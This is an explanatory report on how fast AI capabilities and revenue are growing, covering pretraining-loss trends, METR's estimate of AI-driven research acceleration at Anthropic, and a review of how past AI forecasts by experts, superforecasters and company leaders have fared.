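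Spending depends partly on revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Total growth can accelerate like this even if neither of the main companies speeds up, because the faster-growing one makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. If two companies with those growth rates start with equal revenue, their total grows about 7-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing 10-fold a year once it earns most of the combined revenue.

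Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked, has changed the rate more abruptly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet o3's capability score was 22 points higher, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

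A gain of this kind may not be repeatable. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the training budget, it can grow 50-fold before it takes up half. After that, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. The forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that reinforcement learning's share had almost caught up with that of the first stage of training in Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5. If so, the acceleration would bring the long-run trend forward only once, by less than a year, and growth would then return to its earlier rate.

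Growth had not returned to that rate by spring 2026. The horizon rose from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in April, or one doubling every 2.8 months. Both horizon estimates have wide intervals. One possible reason for the faster growth is that the first stage of training had started to improve again.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In that first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives every correct token 80% has a loss of 0.22.

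In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first and then by 17% a year. Steady growth in computing power would normally make loss fall more slowly over time, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of computation.

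The flat part of the chart supports half of Ge and colleagues' account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Base ability had flattened, at least by this measure, and reasoning had kept total ability growing. But base ability then began to improve again, which would count as a new breakthrough in Ge and colleagues' model.

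A simpler explanation for the steep part is a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released two years of research at once in a model from around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that model in similar terms. If so, the steep growth is mostly catching up, and the average over the whole period better predicts future growth. That average is roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the recent one. gw does not claim to have proved this, but criticises METR for not treating it as the default explanation.

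The chart may also exaggerate the break. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a higher loss per token, and the early progress would look too small. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its code sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape.

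Anthropic's own curve, published in December, also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. A sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss therefore does not imply that capability is growing seven times faster.

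### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems that help to develop their successors could raise the growth rate repeatedly. Researchers' impressions are a poor guide to the size of this effect. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and twofold in its own research, and noted that both figures came with strong cautions. Even if the figures were accurate, progress would not speed up by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. If the speed of progress rose with the 0.4 power of researchers' output, for example, twofold and fourfold gains in output would make progress only 1.3 and 1.7 times as fast.

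METR then looked for the effect in Anthropic's results. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

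The public part of METR's analysis depends on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has sped up by a factor of about two, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

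METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

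The attribution to AI is the weakest step. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, pointed out after the assessment appeared that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic's could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

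When METR includes models from all developers, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4, which fits this explanation. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A company catching up on a technique would produce a similar gap. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so its judgement deserves weight, but the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

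It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress sped up or made a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that reading hard to sustain. dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. A jump raises all later forecasts by the same amount, while a steeper slope raises distant forecasts more.

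If time horizons accelerated by the same factor as Anthropic's scores, their doubling time would fall from 105 days to 55, and they would reach one working month in six months instead of 12. Reaching it would take about eight months with the industry-wide factor of 1.4, and almost 11 months with the lowest estimate, 1.1.

Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research differ by much more. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. METR's *Notes* include a simple model by Thomas Kwa, from February 2026, that predicts 99% automation around 2032. Kwa's model predates most of this year's evidence of acceleration, which is a reason to expect an earlier date. Todd's date is probably too early, because the share of research that AI leads can't exceed 100%, and the last tasks left to people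 are likely to be the hardest to automate.

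## How past projections have fared

Nobody can score forecasts for 2027 and later yet, but the dates of many earlier ones have passed. Scoring a forecast requires a date and a measure that people can still use when the date arrives, and some measures don't last that long. For a survey about 2025, the online publication AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' ability to persuade. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so the question has no answer, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

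A useful forecast also has a range or a probability. A single number is almost always at least slightly wrong, but across many ranges given with 60% confidence, about six in ten should contain the result. One result outside its range shows little, though a long run of misses on the same side suggests bias.

### Tournaments before 2025

Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI forecasting questions with known answers. The analysis found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than actually occurred.

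The error went the other way in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

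The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, though, and superforecasters were further off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored well above expectations on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. AI also won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while the experts had expected this in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

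In RAND's 2026 review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI. They note that each group lacks the other's expertise. The tournament results suggest that knowing the subject helped in forecasting AI benchmark results a few years ahead, which is a much easier problem than predicting AGI.

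### What 421 people expected of 2025

The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents, most with some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
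| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact. Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores in hacking. Some expected SWE-bench Verified scores to reach the maximum quickly, as scores had on other benchmarks.

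The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and an outdated starting point explains about half of that error. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion, 1.4 times as much. Growth was also faster than expected. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold from $6.4 billion, or 1.4 times the forecast growth.

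Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the others. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much they can infer about human-level AI from those scores.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts and company leaders with events up to October 2026. Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that began in June 2025. Todd joined the panel in August.

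| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
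| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

On FrontierMath, Todd forecast a higher score than most of the panel, but with three months of the year left, the forecast was already 62 points too low. Todd had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd's forecast of 23% was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, which were all more than 30 points too low.

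Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated percentage points as equal steps, but on a logistic curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much extra ability as going from 10% to 20%.

Using the logistic curve would have helped, but only with the right starting point. Extending the 2025 rise in FrontierMath scores from 2% to 40.7% along that curve gives about 91% by September 2026. Starting from o3's 24% instead gives only 55%. The 24% score was open to doubt because, as Sarma and colleagues recount, OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Its funding and access became public only on the day it announced the score.

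The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was 2054. In LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. His forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

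Todd's record was better on other questions. Three forecasts fell within their stated ranges, and two missed because they predicted slower change than occurred. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

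On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. At the long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, it would reach just under 20 hours. Growth might have sped up, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

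Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours would take only one more doubling, and nearly 11 months of the year remained. A doubling time of seven months would give about 35 hours by the end of December, still within Cotra's range. A doubling time of 4.3 months would give 68 hours, and a doubling time of 105 days would give 105 hours. Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

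Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because it was so uncertain. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

Long projects may also be easier than their length suggests. People can split a month-long project into parts, which they can't usefully do with a one-hour hunt for a bug. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a longer project while others did the parts, and the measured horizon might rise sharply. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

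Researchers may never be able to score either forecast properly, because METR's spring task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The January median was almost certainly too low, but nobody can tell by how much.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some of the best-known predictions erred the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent ones and had settled five by September. Only one came true, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The others were:

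- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

One success in five looks much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, partly because the scoring differs. If a leader predicts that something will take six months and it takes 12, that counts as a miss in the ledger, while Todd counts it as a six-month delay. The predictions in the ledger are also the most publicized ones, which are probably bolder than average, and Hinton's was made long before the period Todd reviewed.

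Company leaders can see unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors believe their forecasts. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article Todd published in March 2025, raised this concern and recommended relying on experts and superforecasters instead. One superforecaster survey the reader cited had a median AGI date of 2081. The concern was reasonable, but over the next 18 months experts and superforecasters made larger errors than company leaders did.

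*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised this to 70–90%. At 75%, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would arrive after 32 months.

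The forecasters graded their own scenario, but they list clear failures. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. Their largest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they chose to measure it. Even this aggressive scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

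Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is harder to judge. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) leaves the forecast of AGI by 2027 open and rates AI revenue as well behind the $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner sketched. The scorecard used spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic, but by July the two companies' combined revenue had reached $100 billion.

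At least one trend forecast was about right. People who extrapolated the scores of AI forecasting systems had long expected them to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, too little to show who was better. The gap had been 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025, so comparing only those two contests would have suggested that AI was falling behind.

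### Whether to expect even faster progress

The median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. If forecasters keep revising their dates in the same direction, they are probably reacting too slowly, because a forecast should already reflect any change they expect to make later.

But many of the recent misses share a cause, so they should be weighed more like one error than five or six. Progress sped up after 2024, and everyone who had extrapolated the older trend was then too low on mathematics, coding and time horizons.

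Settled forecasts are also a biased sample. Suppose a group of researchers predicts in 2024 that one milestone will arrive in 2040 and another in 2050. By 2026, either prediction can have failed only if the milestone arrived early. If the milestones will instead arrive decades later than predicted, a review in 2026 can't count those errors because the forecasts are still open. Questions about a score on a fixed date, such as FrontierMath at the end of 2025, don't have this problem, and the AI Digest's respondents did well on the FrontierMath question.

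Many forecasters have already adjusted for past underestimation. Todd reports making better forecasts after switching to the faster trend at the end of 2025. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026. A further correction would count the same evidence twice. The record supports using recent growth rates and wider ranges, especially on the fast side, but it doesn't justify moving every date earlier by a fixed amount.

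### Measurable tasks and the rest

Most of the forecasts with clear results concern tasks that a program or a judge can easily score. Cotra's other predictions for 2026 covered a wider range of tasks. In each of five categories, Cotra named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports how these predictions stood on 13 August.

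| Category | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice: not yet |
| Designing games | Simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | High-quality game: not yet |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-standard film of over ten minutes: not yet |
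| Logistics | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: far off |

Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than expected. But the forecast probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August it had completed two or three easier tasks and arguably one harder one, so the forecasts as a whole could still turn out to be well calibrated.

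At the two extremes, AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, and none had planned a wedding from start to finish, although many people would pay for one that could. Planning a wedding takes months of dealing with caterers, guests and changing plans, and nobody can reduce the result to a score. Cotra acknowledges choosing the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A list with more tasks like wedding planning and fewer like Olympiad problems would have made progress look slower.

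### Right about benchmarks, wrong about the economy

The AI Digest's respondents predicted several benchmark scores closely, underestimated revenue by almost half and expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. Sarma and colleagues explain such mixed results by separating three events: an AI with some ability exists, people use it widely, and the economy changes measurably. A benchmark forecast covers only the first event, and the economic change can come much later. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, so the delay for AI could be much shorter.

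Even people who use AI can misjudge how much it helps them. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's models are much better, but the trial shows why users' impressions are a poor basis for economic forecasts.

AI revenue can also be large without changing GDP much. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is a lot for two young companies, but it equals only about a third of 1% of US GDP. A forecaster could have underestimated their revenue by half and still been right that the economy would hardly change. RAND's review rates forecasts of economic impact and of the year AGI will arrive as low in reliability, and trends in computing power and investment as more reliable.
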